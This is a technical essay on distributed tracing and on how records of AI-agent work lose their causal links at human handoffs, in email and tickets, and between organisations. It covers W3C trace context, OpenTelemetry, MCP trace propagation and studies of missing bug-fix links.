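# Broken causal chains in traces of AI-involved work, at human handoffs and between organisations

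## How a trace records what caused what, and four ways the record breaks

Distributed tracing records how one request travels through a software system made up of many separate programs. Each program that handles part of the request writes a short timed record of what it did and passes a few identifiers to the next program. Engineers can use those identifiers to assemble the records into a single account of the request.

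The method developed at large internet companies, where engineers needed to find out why a service was slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that Google had by then run for over two years. One web search at Google could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team, so an engineer who knew only that a search was slow might not be able to guess which service was at fault.

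Traces can also help explain the work of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools over several steps. If an agent orders the wrong goods, a trace can help its owner find out what triggered the order, as long as the work passed from program to program. But much of an organisation's work passes through emails, tickets, conversations, people's approvals or other firms' computers, and the identifiers usually do not go with it. A handoff is a point at which one person, agent or system passes work to another. If nobody can afterwards join the records on the two sides using the identifiers they contain, the handoff is a break, and the connected pieces that remain are fragments.

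### Spans, traces and trace context

The basic record is the span, which describes one operation. In the *Overview* of the specification for OpenTelemetry, an open-source tracing project, a span has a name, start and finish times, a list of attributes, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, meaning the operation that called it. A trace is the set of spans that share one trace identifier.

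A program can record the correct trace identifier and parent in its span only if it receives both from its caller. The identifiers sent with the request are called the trace context, and passing them on at each step is called propagation. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* illustrates this with an online shop. When a customer adds an item to a cart, a program called Frontend requests the item's details from another program, Product Catalog. Frontend puts its trace identifier and span identifier in the request's headers, the labelled lines that come before the content of a web message. Product Catalog reads them, opens a span with the same trace identifier and records Frontend's span as the parent. Standard libraries usually do this automatically.

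Each program sends its finished spans separately to a central store, which groups them by trace identifier. At Google, programs wrote spans to local files and a background process collected them, typically within 15 seconds, although the slowest could take many hours in bad periods. Sigelman and colleagues kept the spans separate from the replies because a trace could run to thousands of spans while a reply was often under ten kilobytes, so sending them together would have swamped the reply data. Either route can therefore fail while the other works, so a span can be lost even though the context arrived, or the reverse.

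### One header, field by field

Tracing vendors once had their own formats for the context, and a trace often stopped where one vendor's tool met another's. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, agreed a common one. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header named traceparent and gives this example:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

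The value has 55 characters in four fields, with a hyphen between each.

| Field | Value here | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | 1 byte | The version of the format |
| Trace identifier | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | 16 bytes | The whole trace; it stays the same at every step |
| Parent identifier | b7ad6b7169203331 | 8 bytes | The sender's own span; it changes whenever a new span becomes the sender |
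| Flags | 01 | 1 byte | The last bit is on if the sender may have recorded its part |

The third field's name can mislead, because the field holds the identifier of the sender's span, which is a parent only from the receiver's point of view. The fourth field carries a flag because many systems record only a sample of their requests, and a receiver that follows the sender's choice avoids half-recorded traces. The flag is only a recommendation, since the receiver may be under heavier load or may not trust the sender. A second level of the standard, still a candidate when W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) took effect, adds another flag. OpenTelemetry explains that a sender uses this flag to declare that 56 bits of the trace identifier are random enough for tools to base sampling decisions on them.

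W3C follows the example request through three services. The table below shows the identifiers as the three resulting spans would hold them, assuming the request began at the first service.

| Service | Trace identifier | Own span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0af7…319c | b7ad6b7169203331 | none |
| Second | 0af7…319c | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | b7ad6b7169203331 |
| Third | 0af7…319c | b9c7c989f97918e1 | 00f067aa0ba902b7 |

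To rebuild the request, software collects every span with that trace identifier, finds the one without a parent (the root) and places each of the others under the span whose identifier matches its parent field. The result is a tree, in this case one without branches. Branches appear when an operation calls several others. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives an example in which a root span called "hello" has two children, both with 051581bf3cb55c13 in the parent field. One child has an end time four hours later than its parent's, evidently a mistake in the documentation, but the tree is still correct because the software doesn't use the times to build it.

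A child's record contains its parent's identifier, but the parent's record doesn't list its children. If a child's record never reaches the store, nothing in the parent's record shows that it is missing.

### What a parent pointer asserts

A parent pointer records that one operation invoked another, which is less than people usually mean by "caused". It doesn't record why. If the parent of a purchase order's span is an agent's run, the two records would look the same whether the agent ordered because stock was low, because an instruction required an order every Friday, or because it misread a number. The pointer also doesn't show that the outcome would have been different without the parent. The agent's run is still the order's parent even if a nightly program would have ordered the same part anyway.

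Sigelman and colleagues ran into the difference in practice, finding that Dapper's traces omitted some causes and suggested the wrong ones in other cases. A request could be slow because other requests were ahead of it in a queue, but none of those would appear among its ancestors in the tree. Some programs saved up several requests and wrote them to disk together, which made a single request appear responsible for the whole batch. Dapper also sometimes attached an operation to an unrelated event.

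When an agent reads an email and then places an order, the trace typically records the two actions as sibling spans under the span for the agent's run. The text of the email may have determined what the agent ordered, but no pointer links the two spans.

Some work does not fit a tree with one parent per span. A span link handles this by letting a span refer to another span that is not its parent and often belongs to a different trace. OpenTelemetry's example is a job that waits in a queue and starts at an unpredictable time. The job gets its own trace, with a link to the trace of the operation that queued it. A span that handles a batch can likewise link to each request in the batch. The specification requires only that the two spans be causally related, which is a looser relation than invocation. As with a parent pointer, the earlier span's identifiers must still reach the program that writes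 the later span.

Programs can also send along their own values, known as baggage. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024) defines a separate header for them, with entries such as `userId=alice`, and compliant platforms must pass on at least 64 entries as long as the total stays within 8,192 bytes. A purchase-order number sent this way could give people something more meaningful to search for than 32 random characters. But baggage becomes part of a span only if a program copies it there, and OpenTelemetry warns that baggage has no built-in protection against tampering.

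### An order for the wrong part

A manufacturer uses an agent to keep parts in stock. The agent detects that stock of a part is low and drafts an order. It emails the supplier to ask for a price and a delivery date, then stops at an approval gate, where it waits for a person to allow the next action. At the supplier, a salesperson pastes the email into a chatbot, which suggests a substitute part, and the salesperson offers that part in the reply. The manufacturer's engineer and a manager discuss the offer on a call and accept it. The manager clicks "approve". The agent resumes, reads the supplier's reply and orders the substitute. The part that arrives a week later is the wrong one.

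Suppose the manufacturer, the supplier and the company behind the chatbot all trace their own software carefully. Suppose also that the approval page does not keep the identifiers of the agent's earlier run, and that the supplier's ordering system starts a new trace for each outside order.

| Step | Span? | Who holds it | Fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks stock, drafts the order, sends the email | Yes | Manufacturer | A |
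| Salesperson reads the email and pastes it into the chatbot | No, until the chatbot receives the text | – | – |
| Chatbot suggests a substitute | Yes | Chatbot company | B |
| Salesperson decides to offer it and replies | No | – | – |
| Engineer and manager accept it on a call | No | – | – |
| Manager clicks "approve"; agent resumes and sends the order | Yes | Manufacturer | C |
| Supplier's system books the order | Yes | Supplier | D |
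| Warehouse scans the delivery | Yes | Manufacturer | E |

The result is five fragments, held by three companies. Each is a valid trace on its own, with a root and no broken pointers. Fragment C runs from the manager's click to the order for the substitute, so anyone who had only that fragment would reasonably conclude that the manager chose the part. The suggestion is in fragment B, and no fragment records what the engineer thought about the substitute.

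### Four kinds of gap

The missing pieces in this story are missing for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one may be useless for another.

**Lost records.** A program can write a span that never reaches the store. Huye (2026), in *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss*, attributes this mainly to overload, when spans enter temporary storage faster than the system can clear them, and to failures of the collecting software. Huye found such holes in 5 to 40 percent of traces in production data. If the lost span had children, their parent identifier now matches nothing in the store. They still carry the trace identifier, so an investigator can tell which trace they belong to but not where they fit in it. If the lost span had no children, nothing shows that it existed. In the example, the manufacturer might lose the span for drafting the order and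 be left with an email span that points to a missing parent.

A second copy of the missing span repairs the gap completely. If there is no copy, a short summary of the request's ancestry, passed along with the context as Huye proposes, can show where the surviving spans belong. This restores the shape of the tree, but not the contents of the missing span.

In the case of **dropped context**, both sides kept their records, but the identifiers did not get across. Under the processing rules in W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), a candidate version of the standard, a program that receives a request without a traceparent header creates a new trace identifier. No error appears, and the second trace has its own root and looks exactly like a fresh request. W3C's 2025 charter lists this among the reasons traces are often broken, along with programs that restart the trace on purpose. The standard covers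 HTTP, the protocol of the web, and leaves other channels to separate extensions. The same charter removed work on such extensions from the W3C group's programme.

The break between fragments A and C is of this kind. The manufacturer can prevent it in future orders by storing the trace context with the paused order, so that the agent either continues the old trace or links to it when it resumes. For the order that has already gone wrong, the manufacturer has to rely on correlation, which means joining records after the event by their times, contents or business numbers. The draft and the final order probably share an order number, so a correct match is likely. The match is still an inference, and its strength depends on how many other orders could have matched.

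**Records that another party holds.** The chatbot company has fragment B and the supplier has fragment D. Both records are intact, but the manufacturer cannot see them. Improving its own tracing won't help, because it needs access through a contract, a request or a court order. It also needs a reference that both sides recorded at the time. Without one, the chatbot company would have to search its logs for a conversation that somebody at another firm had on a certain afternoon. Trace identifiers could serve as that reference, but companies have reasons to remove them from data entering or leaving their systems. OpenTelemetry's own advice on outside services is to consider neither sending trace context to them nor trusting the context they send. Delay adds to the problem, because the record is lost once its holder deletes the logs on schedule.

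**Some steps are never recorded.** The engineer's judgement on the call and the salesperson's decision to trust the chatbot were not software operations, so tracing did not capture them. Software steps can also go unrecorded, because a program may have no tracing in it or may have left the request out of its sample. Sigelman and colleagues found that sampling one request in thousands was enough for many of Google's uses, which were mostly about performance. At that rate, a particular order that someone needs to explain will probably have no trace. They also could not work out exactly what share of Google's programs Dapper covered, because Dapper cannot detect a program that produces no trace data.

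The only full remedy for such steps is to record them as they happen, whether by adding tracing to the program, setting the system to keep every trace in which an agent spends money, or writing down what people decided on the call and why. Afterwards, people can only rely on memory. A week later the engineer can explain why the substitute seemed acceptable, and the explanation may well be true, but it is new evidence from someone who now knows that the part did not fit. Correlation cannot help, because the step left no record to match.

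One handoff can involve several of these gaps. The email to the supplier did not carry the context, the salesperson's reading of the email was not recorded, and the chatbot's answer was stored by another company. Even if the chatbot company handed over its log, someone would have to match it to the email by its wording, and the salesperson's reasons would still be missing. The manufacturer would find it hard to tell from its own store which gaps had occurred. When a record is lost, a pointer to it sometimes remains, but each of the other three gaps leaves one trace that ends, here with a sent email, and another that begins with a click.

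## Breaks inside one organisation's software

Studies of three large internet firms found many incomplete traces, even though tracing should work best where one firm controls every program that handles a request. Such a firm can add tracing to all of those programs, and no identifier has to cross into another company's systems.

### How much is missing

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analysed 6.5 million traces that Meta collected on one day in December 2022. Meta's tracing system makes some missing records easy to see. When one program calls another, the caller's record shows that it sent a message. If the receiver leaves no record, the software puts a placeholder where that record should be.

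In a workload that ranks items such as the posts in a user's feed, 80 percent of the call paths that reached a depth of three services ended in a placeholder. The average trace in that workload was only 2.3 services deep, so most traces were unaffected. The losses were mainly in the deepest requests, and the trace doesn't show how much work lay beyond a placeholder. Agent traces may be deeper than this average. If an agent calls a second agent, which calls a tool, which queries a database, the trace is already four levels deep.

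Some of Meta's paths ended early because the company limits how much trace data each service may produce. Others ended early because records were missing or a program had no tracing. Long pauses can also split a trace. Meta's software groups records that arrive close together, and if the gap is too long, it puts the later records in a separate group. Only the first group triggers automatic analysis, so the analysis may cover only part of the request.

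A hole is a run of one or more missing records on a path. The range of 5 to 40 percent quoted earlier for traces with holes comes from Huye's later work on public data from Uber and the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba.

| | Alibaba 2021 | Alibaba 2022 | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one hole | 41.21% | 9.72% | 5.72% |
| Holes per affected trace, 99th percentile | 84 | 17 | 193 |
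| Share of holes with only one missing call | 58.28% | 70.58% | not measured |

The figures in the first row are minimums, because a missing final call cannot be detected. Alibaba's apparent improvement between the two years may not be real, because the two datasets may not cover the same applications. Alibaba has not given researchers a definite explanation for the losses.

Huye also reports that 99.48 percent of Alibaba's 2021 traces and 85.77 percent of its 2022 traces contain errors. These much higher figures use a wider definition that counts any departure from Alibaba's own description of its data as an error. Alibaba normally writes two rows for a two-way call between services, one from the caller and one from the receiver. The most common error is that one of these rows is missing. The other still records which service called which, so the trace loses only a time measurement. A two-way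 call counts as a hole only if both rows are missing. A hole would hinder someone trying to find out what triggered an order, but they could usually ignore a single missing row.

### Repairing a trace from spare information

Alibaba's traces are easier to repair than most because each call's number includes the number of the call that led to it. Call 0.2.1.1 came from call 0.2.1, which came from call 0.2. Huye's repair tool, Casper, uses these numbers to restore missing calls. Suppose the surviving records show that service A called service B in call 0.2, and that C called D in call 0.2.1.1. Casper removes the last part of the longer number, finds no record of 0.2.1 and adds that call. It can also identify the two services involved, since B must have called C. If two calls in a row are missing, Casper can still add both, but it cannot identify the service between them.

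Casper also handles a second fault, in which a program gives several calls the same label. Suppose B calls C twice and D once, and labels all three calls 0.3.1. Casper estimates the number of calls from the rows and response times and gives each call its own label. It can then attach anything D did next, because there was only one call to D. If C then called another service, the data doesn't show which of the two calls to C was responsible, so Casper deletes that later call.

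On a sample of 2.2 million traces from 2021, Casper raised the share of complete traces from 58.32 to 83.82 percent, and for 2022 it raised the share from 86.42 to 98.6 percent. A trace counts as complete if Casper could place every call number it found, so a trace can count as complete even if its final call is missing. Huye had no perfect copy of the original requests to compare with.

Most firms could not use Casper on their own data, because OpenTelemetry's span identifiers are random and contain no ancestry. The ancestry summaries mentioned earlier, which Huye calls bridges, would make up for this. The programs carry the information, called breadcrumbs, in baggage and save it in some of their spans.

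Three versions preserve different amounts of detail. The most detailed lists every ancestor by its identifier and records the order in which a program made its calls. If a surviving span lists A, B and C as its ancestors and only A's record remains, software can put B and C back in the right order. A more compact version replaces the list with a Bloom filter, a pattern of bits that software can check for an identifier, with a small chance of a false match. Software checks the surviving spans against the filter to find the nearest surviving ancestor, then uses the difference in depth to work out how many spans are missing. This version also carries short notes about where the request branched, which help to restore the tree. The most compact version drops those notes and shows only which fragments connect.

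When Huye tested a prototype on a small social-network application, the breadcrumbs had a negligible effect on response times until the system approached its limit of about 750 requests a second. In separate tests on artificial traces, the middle version added less than 45 bytes per span on average when programs saved the breadcrumbs at every third step. These tests measured only overhead, and in February 2026 Huye was still evaluating how accurately bridges rebuild a trace. Bridges also depend on the last span of each path reaching the store, and those spans often come from databases under heavy load, which are among the most likely to lose records.

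Huye argues against filling holes in a trace with what similar requests usually do, because an overloaded system probably loses records of unusual behaviour more often than records of ordinary behaviour. Many programs also vary too much to predict. In the 2021 data, about 60 percent of calls came from programs whose next calls could not be reliably inferred from similar requests. The method would be least useful to someone investigating one strange order, since it would fill the hole with whatever normally happens.

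### When the work continues without its context

Bridges rest on the assumption that the context and the request arrive or are lost together, since both travel in the same message. If the message is lost, the breadcrumbs are lost with it, but the work stops too, so the trace correctly ends there. While the work continues, only the records can go missing, because they travel to the store separately. Huye also assumes that the firm has set up its tracing correctly.

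Human handoffs violate the first assumption. When the manufacturer's agent emails the supplier, the salesperson continues the work without the trace context. Breadcrumbs would not help, because they travel with the trace identifier and would be lost with it.

Software can also separate work from its context. Alibaba's repeated call numbers are a mild case: the requests succeeded but carried the wrong context. In agent systems the context is often lost entirely, because work passes through channels that have no headers or through programs that do not forward them.

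Traces commonly break at queues. *Distributed tracing for agentic workflows with OpenTelemetry* (Fabio Massimo Ercoli, Red Hat, 2026) describes an agent that handles staff requests for IT help. A request typed into Slack goes to a request manager, which publishes it as an event. A separate layer routes the event to the agent, which may then search a knowledge base, call a language model or use a tool. The agent's answer returns to Slack as another event. The trace stays whole only if each of these programs passes on the trace context.

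Ercoli's team found such a gap in Llama Stack, the software that ran the language model and its tool calls. Versions 0.2 and 0.3 did not automatically pass the trace context to the tools' servers when the agent used one of the main interfaces, so the team had to add the traceparent header to the tool settings.

OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* describes a different problem, caused by long-lived connections. Dapr is an open-source toolkit for building distributed applications. Its workflow engine runs beside the application and sends it tasks over a single connection that stays open. An ordinary web request has its own headers, but this connection sends headers only when it opens, so later tasks cannot add any. The engine recorded its own spans correctly, but the tasks reached the application without a parent span, so any outside calls they made started new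 traces.

The contributors solved this by writing the trace context into the task message. They changed the library that prepares the messages, then changed the Java library that receives them so that it restores the context before the task runs. In their demonstration, this joined the original request, the workflow and the outside calls, which had appeared as separate traces, into one trace. They still had to work out where span links would describe delayed work better than parent pointers.

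### Carrying the context into a tool call

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which sends messages to an MCP server that provides the tools. Messages to a remote server usually travel over HTTP. If the server runs on the same machine, the client can send them through standard input, a channel for passing text to a program. Standard input has no headers, so a tracing method that relied on HTTP headers would not work for local tools connected this way.

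The protocol's solution is to put the context inside the message, as the Dapr contributors did. Every MCP request can include a field called `_meta` for information about the request. A request from the manufacturer's agent to check its stock might look like this, with the fields that tracing does not need left out:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "part": "P-4471" },
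    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value has the same four fields as the web header. If both sides support it, the call proceeds as follows:

1. The agent's application opens a span for the tool call.
2. The MCP client writes the trace identifier and the identifier of that span into `_meta`.
3. The message travels to the server, by whichever channel the two programs use.
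4. The server reads the value and opens its own span, with the same trace identifier and the client's span as its parent.
5. If the tool then queries a stock database over HTTP, the server's tracing library sends the context on in an ordinary header.

Several programs did this before the protocol's documentation mentioned it, and they risked choosing different names for the field. In December 2025, a proposal from Sentry (2025), which makes error-monitoring software, placed the context under `sentry-trace`, and a reviewer asked whether it could use `traceparent` instead. A server that looks for one name will ignore the other, so the trace breaks even though the context arrived. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which covers messages between client programs and agents, warns of the same kind of mismatch.

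The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project changes its standard through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SEP-414 fixed the names of MCP's tracing fields as `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, with values in W3C's formats. (`tracestate` holds additional data for particular tracing vendors.) MCP normally expects a custom field name to begin with a prefix that identifies its owner. SEP-414 exempts these three because a prefix would have broken the programs that already used the plain names.

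### Status and adoption

SEP-414 has "Final" status and is part of the version of MCP released on 28 July 2026. The changelog lists it among the minor changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This version of the standard reserves the three names for OpenTelemetry trace context and specifies the format of the values "when present", but it does not require a client to send them. A client and a server can therefore both follow the standard and still produce two unconnected traces.

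The same release removed sessions from the protocol. Until then, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in later requests. Now each request must contain everything the server needs, and the server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection. Engineers who used session identifiers to group a server's records need another way to do so, and the trace context is an obvious candidate.

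The project's main libraries, written in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, all supported the new version on the day it appeared, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A library can support the version without sending the context automatically. The Python library does send it automatically, because a change by Kludex (2026) makes it write the context into outgoing requests and read it from incoming ones. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, this works natively only in version 2 of the Python library. With version 1, the toolkit has to patch the library's private code to get the same result on the server side.

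The Ruby library leaves more to the developer. Its change, *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, guarantees that the trace context values pass through and supplies constants for their names, but developers have to connect the values to a tracing system themselves. According to its description, the change follows the TypeScript library's approach. A firm with some agents in Python and others in TypeScript might therefore get connected traces from one group and fragments from the other.

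Many firms route traffic between the client and the server through a gateway, a program that checks requests and forwards them, and this can also interfere with traces. A user of the Kong gateway, punitmahes, asked its developers in *Support for OpenTelemetry Context Propagation for MCP via _meta field* to support reading the context from the message body, so that traces would continue through the gateway. Another problem arises when a request has one context in its HTTP header and a different one in `_meta`. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, uses the context from HTTP if there is one and ignores the other. If a gateway had started a new trace and put its context in the header, the tool's span would join the gateway's trace instead of the agent's.

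MCP is very widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP libraries and announced that support for the new version was reaching Claude products. But download counts include old versions and automated installations, and do not show how many tool calls carry a trace context.

A firm can check its own systems directly. Kludex's change includes a test that has a client call a tool and confirms that the spans on both sides share a trace identifier. Huye recommends developing tools to check context propagation in any service before a firm deploys a new version. The check has to come early because dropped context produces no error.

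## Email, tickets and conversation

An engineer can fix a program that drops the trace context. Breaks in email, tickets and conversation are harder to fix, because a person carries the work between steps and no library can make that person pass on a random 32-character trace ID. Emails and tickets have their own identifiers, which an investigator can use if they survive ordinary handling and someone has linked them to the traces on either side.

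### What an email carries

Almost every mail program gives a new message an identifier, in a header named Message-ID. When someone replies, their mail program adds two more headers. In-Reply-To contains the Message-ID of the message they are answering, and References lists the earlier messages in the conversation, oldest first. RFC 5322 (2008), the internet standard for email format, tells the program to build this list by copying the References of the message being answered and adding that message's own identifier at the end.

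Suppose that the engineer in the story of the wrong part had written to the supplier with a question. The three emails would then have these headers, with the identifiers shortened:

| Email | Message-ID | In-Reply-To | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's request for a price | a1@manufacturer | none | none |
| Salesperson's reply | b2@supplier | a1@manufacturer | a1@manufacturer |
| Engineer's question | c3@manufacturer | b2@supplier | a1@manufacturer, b2@supplier |

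An email's In-Reply-To header works like a parent pointer, and its References header works like the list of ancestors that Huye proposes for software requests. If someone deletes the salesperson's reply, the References header on the engineer's question still shows that the question belongs to this conversation and that a message is missing between it and the earlier ones.

Mailing-list archives use these headers to display discussions, so nobody has to sort the messages by hand. In 2013, developers of the database MariaDB discussed why so few of their tickets led to the matching code. A reply by Spadim (2013) has `20130809163348.GC10005@pslp2` in its In-Reply-To header, and the archive lists two earlier messages as its references.

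The sender and recipient of an email normally hold the same Message-ID, even if they work for different companies. The manufacturer's agent could save the Message-ID of its request in the span for sending it. The salesperson's reply carries that value in In-Reply-To, so when the agent reads the reply, it can look up the earlier span and record a span link to it. That would connect fragment C, which ends in the order, to fragment A without help from the supplier. The chatbot's suggestion in fragment B would still be missing.

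This works only while people press "reply". Other ordinary actions leave less behind.

| What the person does | What happens to the link |
|---|---|
| Replies | The new email refers to the old one |
| Forwards the email | Depends on the mail program; the quoted text usually shows the sender and date but no Message-ID |
| Forwards it as an attachment | The original survives inside the new email, with its headers |
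| Writes a fresh email about the same matter | The new email refers to nothing |
| Copies the text into another program | The text arrives without any headers |
| Replies to an old email to start a new subject | The new email refers to an unrelated one |

The last row describes a false link rather than a missing one. People often find an old email from a colleague and press "reply" to avoid looking up the address. Software that relies on the headers will attach the new subject to the old conversation.

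Sending the trace context itself by email would not help much. A program can put the context in a custom header, but the recipient's mail program will not normally copy that header into the reply, so the context would reach the supplier but not return. The standard headers come back because mail programs have handled them for decades.

### Ticket numbers and links made by hand

A ticket is an entry in a tracking system for one problem, request or piece of work. Its number usually stays the same when someone renames, reassigns or closes the ticket. The number is also short enough to say on the phone or type into an email, so it can pass through channels that would lose a trace identifier, provided someone includes it.

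Most of the evidence on how often people link related records comes from software development, where researchers can compare two public sources. Developers report faults in a bug tracker, which gives each report, or ticket, a number. They store changes to the code in a separate system as commits, each with a message that describes the change. Developers usually connect the two by typing the ticket's number into the commit message, according to *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes* (2026), which uses records from Apache projects such as Hadoop and Lucene. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) lists this among the best practices for bug reports, because it lets people find the code that fixed a bug and the reason for a particular change.

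Apache's tracker also lets people link one ticket to another with a label such as "is caused by" or "is broken by". These labels record more than a parent pointer does, because someone has looked at a fault and concluded that earlier work caused it. That conclusion can be wrong, and the label exists only if the person added it.

People often don't link tickets to commits. In the MariaDB discussion, Petrunia (2013) confirmed that he had added links to his own commits in one ticket, but said that no rule required this and that developers closed many tickets without doing it.

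Even when people write the number, software may fail to recognise it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *ReLink*, found developers writing "solve problem 681", "see #149" and "Fixed for #239", and mention one who typed "fic 239". A looser search catches more of these but also produces false links. Stephan (2012) reported an example from LibreOffice, an office software project, where a pattern meant to turn issue numbers into links accepted a capital I followed by digits. The project's change identifiers also began with a capital I, so the software linked them to unrelated old tickets. He suggested requiring a # sign.

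A correct link can also fail because the record it points to is lost. *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) describes a check of 1,000 commits in which automatic methods had found no link to Apache's current tracker. Forty of them referred to tickets in an older tracker whose data was no longer available, so the links failed years later even though the developers had recorded them properly.

### Speech and meeting transcripts

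Spoken conversation has no identifier. If the engineer and the manager discuss the substitute part on a call, there is no record unless one of them writes a note or a program transcribes the call. A note such as "Accepted the substitute for order 7731, same thread size, call with the engineer" takes a few seconds to write and preserves the order number and a reason, but someone has to realise at the time that the decision might matter later.

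AI transcription reduces that dependence. Meeting software can transcribe the call with speakers' names and times, and a language model can then summarise it and list the agreed actions. The transcript would show whether the engineer had checked the measurements or simply trusted the supplier.

But a transcript usually has an identifier for the meeting and nothing that refers to the agent's trace. The transcript records a step that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so the break in the chain is now a case of dropped context. A search for the part number may find nothing, because people on a call say "the other one" or "what they offered us". The manager could fix this by putting the order number in the meeting title or adding the meeting's identifier to the order.

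A model's summary of a call needs more caution than the transcript. "The team accepted the substitute" could be a fair summary of a call in which the engineer accepted it on condition that the supplier confirmed the thread size. If the firm keeps only the summary, nobody can recover the condition or find out that the model left it out. Even a full transcript records only what people said. The engineer may have agreed because of a drawing they had looked at that morning and never mentioned.

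### One decision, many messages

Giving each span one parent suits most software, but people combine information from several sources. The manager who accepted the substitute may have relied on the supplier's offer, the engineer's opinion, a complaint from the production line and a spending limit set the month before, so the decision has no single parent. One email from the supplier might also lead the manufacturer to place an order, change a drawing and cancel a different purchase, each on a different day.

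The email standard, RFC 5322, has the same difficulty. It allows In-Reply-To to contain the identifiers of several messages, so a reply can have several parents. But it advises against building a References list for such a reply, because some mail programs treat every reply as having only one parent. In practice a person presses "reply" on one message and draws on others that the headers don't list.

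*Traceability in the Wild* (2018) counted links between tickets and commits in six open-source projects. In the database project Derby, 1,093 of 2,638 bug reports and similar tickets had a link to one commit, 273 had links to several, and 1,272 had none. Of Derby's 3,735 commits, 175 referred to more than one bug or improvement. A tree that places each commit under the ticket that led to it can represent a ticket with several commits, but it can't show all the links of those 175 commits, because each item in a tree has only one parent.

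Span links can represent any number of causes, but someone still has to decide which ones to record. Software could list everything the manager opened in the hour before approving the order, but that might be 40 emails, most of them irrelevant, and the list would omit the spending limit from the month before. The manager could name the messages that mattered, but would have to remember them correctly and be willing to disclose them. An investigator needs to know whether a link came from software, which shows only that the message was available, or from a person who considered the message relevant.

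### How many links people leave out

In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) measured how often developers linked fixed bugs to the commits that fixed them. They collected records from five open-source projects and used existing datasets for Eclipse, a programming tool, and AspectJ, a related project. Their software searched commit messages for numbers that could refer to bug reports and removed obvious non-matches such as dates and release numbers. It then checked that the report existed and that someone had recorded work on the fix within seven days before or after the commit.

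| Project | Fixed bugs | With a link to a commit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 343 | 31% |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% |
| Netbeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% |

A poor search could have produced these low figures, so the researchers checked its results by hand. Among 1,500 commit messages that the software had marked as unlinked, they found six with a link it had missed. Among 30,000 marked as linked, they found six mistakes. In the projects they searched themselves, almost all the missing links were ones that developers had never written.

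Other projects have similar gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement on two small Android projects and found links for 55 of 135 fixed bugs in one and 54 of 101 in the other. *Traceability in the Wild* found no commit for about 42 percent of bugs across its six projects. The projects differed widely, with no link for 15 percent of commits in Derby and about 76 percent in Maven, a tool for building software.

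An unlinked bug still usually has a cause and a fix that someone could find. Wu and colleagues give an example from ZXing, a library for reading barcodes. A user reported that the program did not work on a Nokia 5300. A developer then committed a change whose message said only that a program's name was "ZXingMIDlet", not "ZXingMidlet". The message gave no bug number and almost nothing else that would have led a reader to the Nokia report. But the same developer had written in the report that day that the error involved those two spellings, and the code confirmed the connection. Recovering one link this way is easy enough, but doing it for every commit takes a lot of work. Bachmann, Bird and others later had a core developer of the Apache web server go through all 493 commits from a six-week period.

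### Which links are missing

If people left out links at random, the gaps would do less harm, because researchers could treat the remaining links as a fair sample. Bird and colleagues tested whether the gaps were random by comparing the linked bugs with all the fixed bugs in each project.

Developers took less care over serious bugs than minor ones, contrary to what the researchers expected, in the three projects that had both severity ratings and links the researchers had carefully collected themselves. In the Apache web server, 63 percent of fixed minor bugs had links, but only 15 percent of fixed "blockers", the category for faults that stop people from using or working on the software. Anyone who studied only the linked bugs would see too many minor bugs and too few of the worst ones.

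Bugs closed by more experienced people were also more likely to be linked. In Eclipse, the typical person who closed a linked bug had already closed 457 others, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs. The same tendency appeared in every dataset except AspectJ, though only weakly in Apache. AspectJ seems to be an exception because three people closed 81 percent of its fixed bugs, and each of them linked between 20 and 30 percent of their own. Their links were just as incomplete as other people's, but they linked at similar rates, so the sample was not distorted.

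Bird and colleagues checked whether deadlines explained the missing links, and found no evidence that bugs closed near a release were less likely to be linked. They did not establish why serious bugs had fewer links.

To test whether the distortion mattered, they trained a program to predict where bugs would occur. When trained on all the linked bugs in one of the Eclipse datasets, it caught around 90 percent of the bugs in every severity category. When trained only on minor bugs, it caught minor bugs more reliably than serious ones. They had exaggerated the bias for this test and could test only on linked bugs, so the experiment is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. A firm that used linked cases to learn which of its agents' orders go wrong would risk the same error.

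Better tools can prevent much of this. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, studied IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to name a ticket before they could submit a change. Of 13,367 fixed tickets, 82 percent had a link, far above the best figure in the table. The bias by severity had disappeared, but the bias by experience remained. Nguyen and colleagues therefore attributed the remaining bias to the way the team worked rather than to forgotten links. The study covered one commercial team of about 200 developers, whose bug tracker was part of the product they were building, so they had unusually good reasons to maintain the links.

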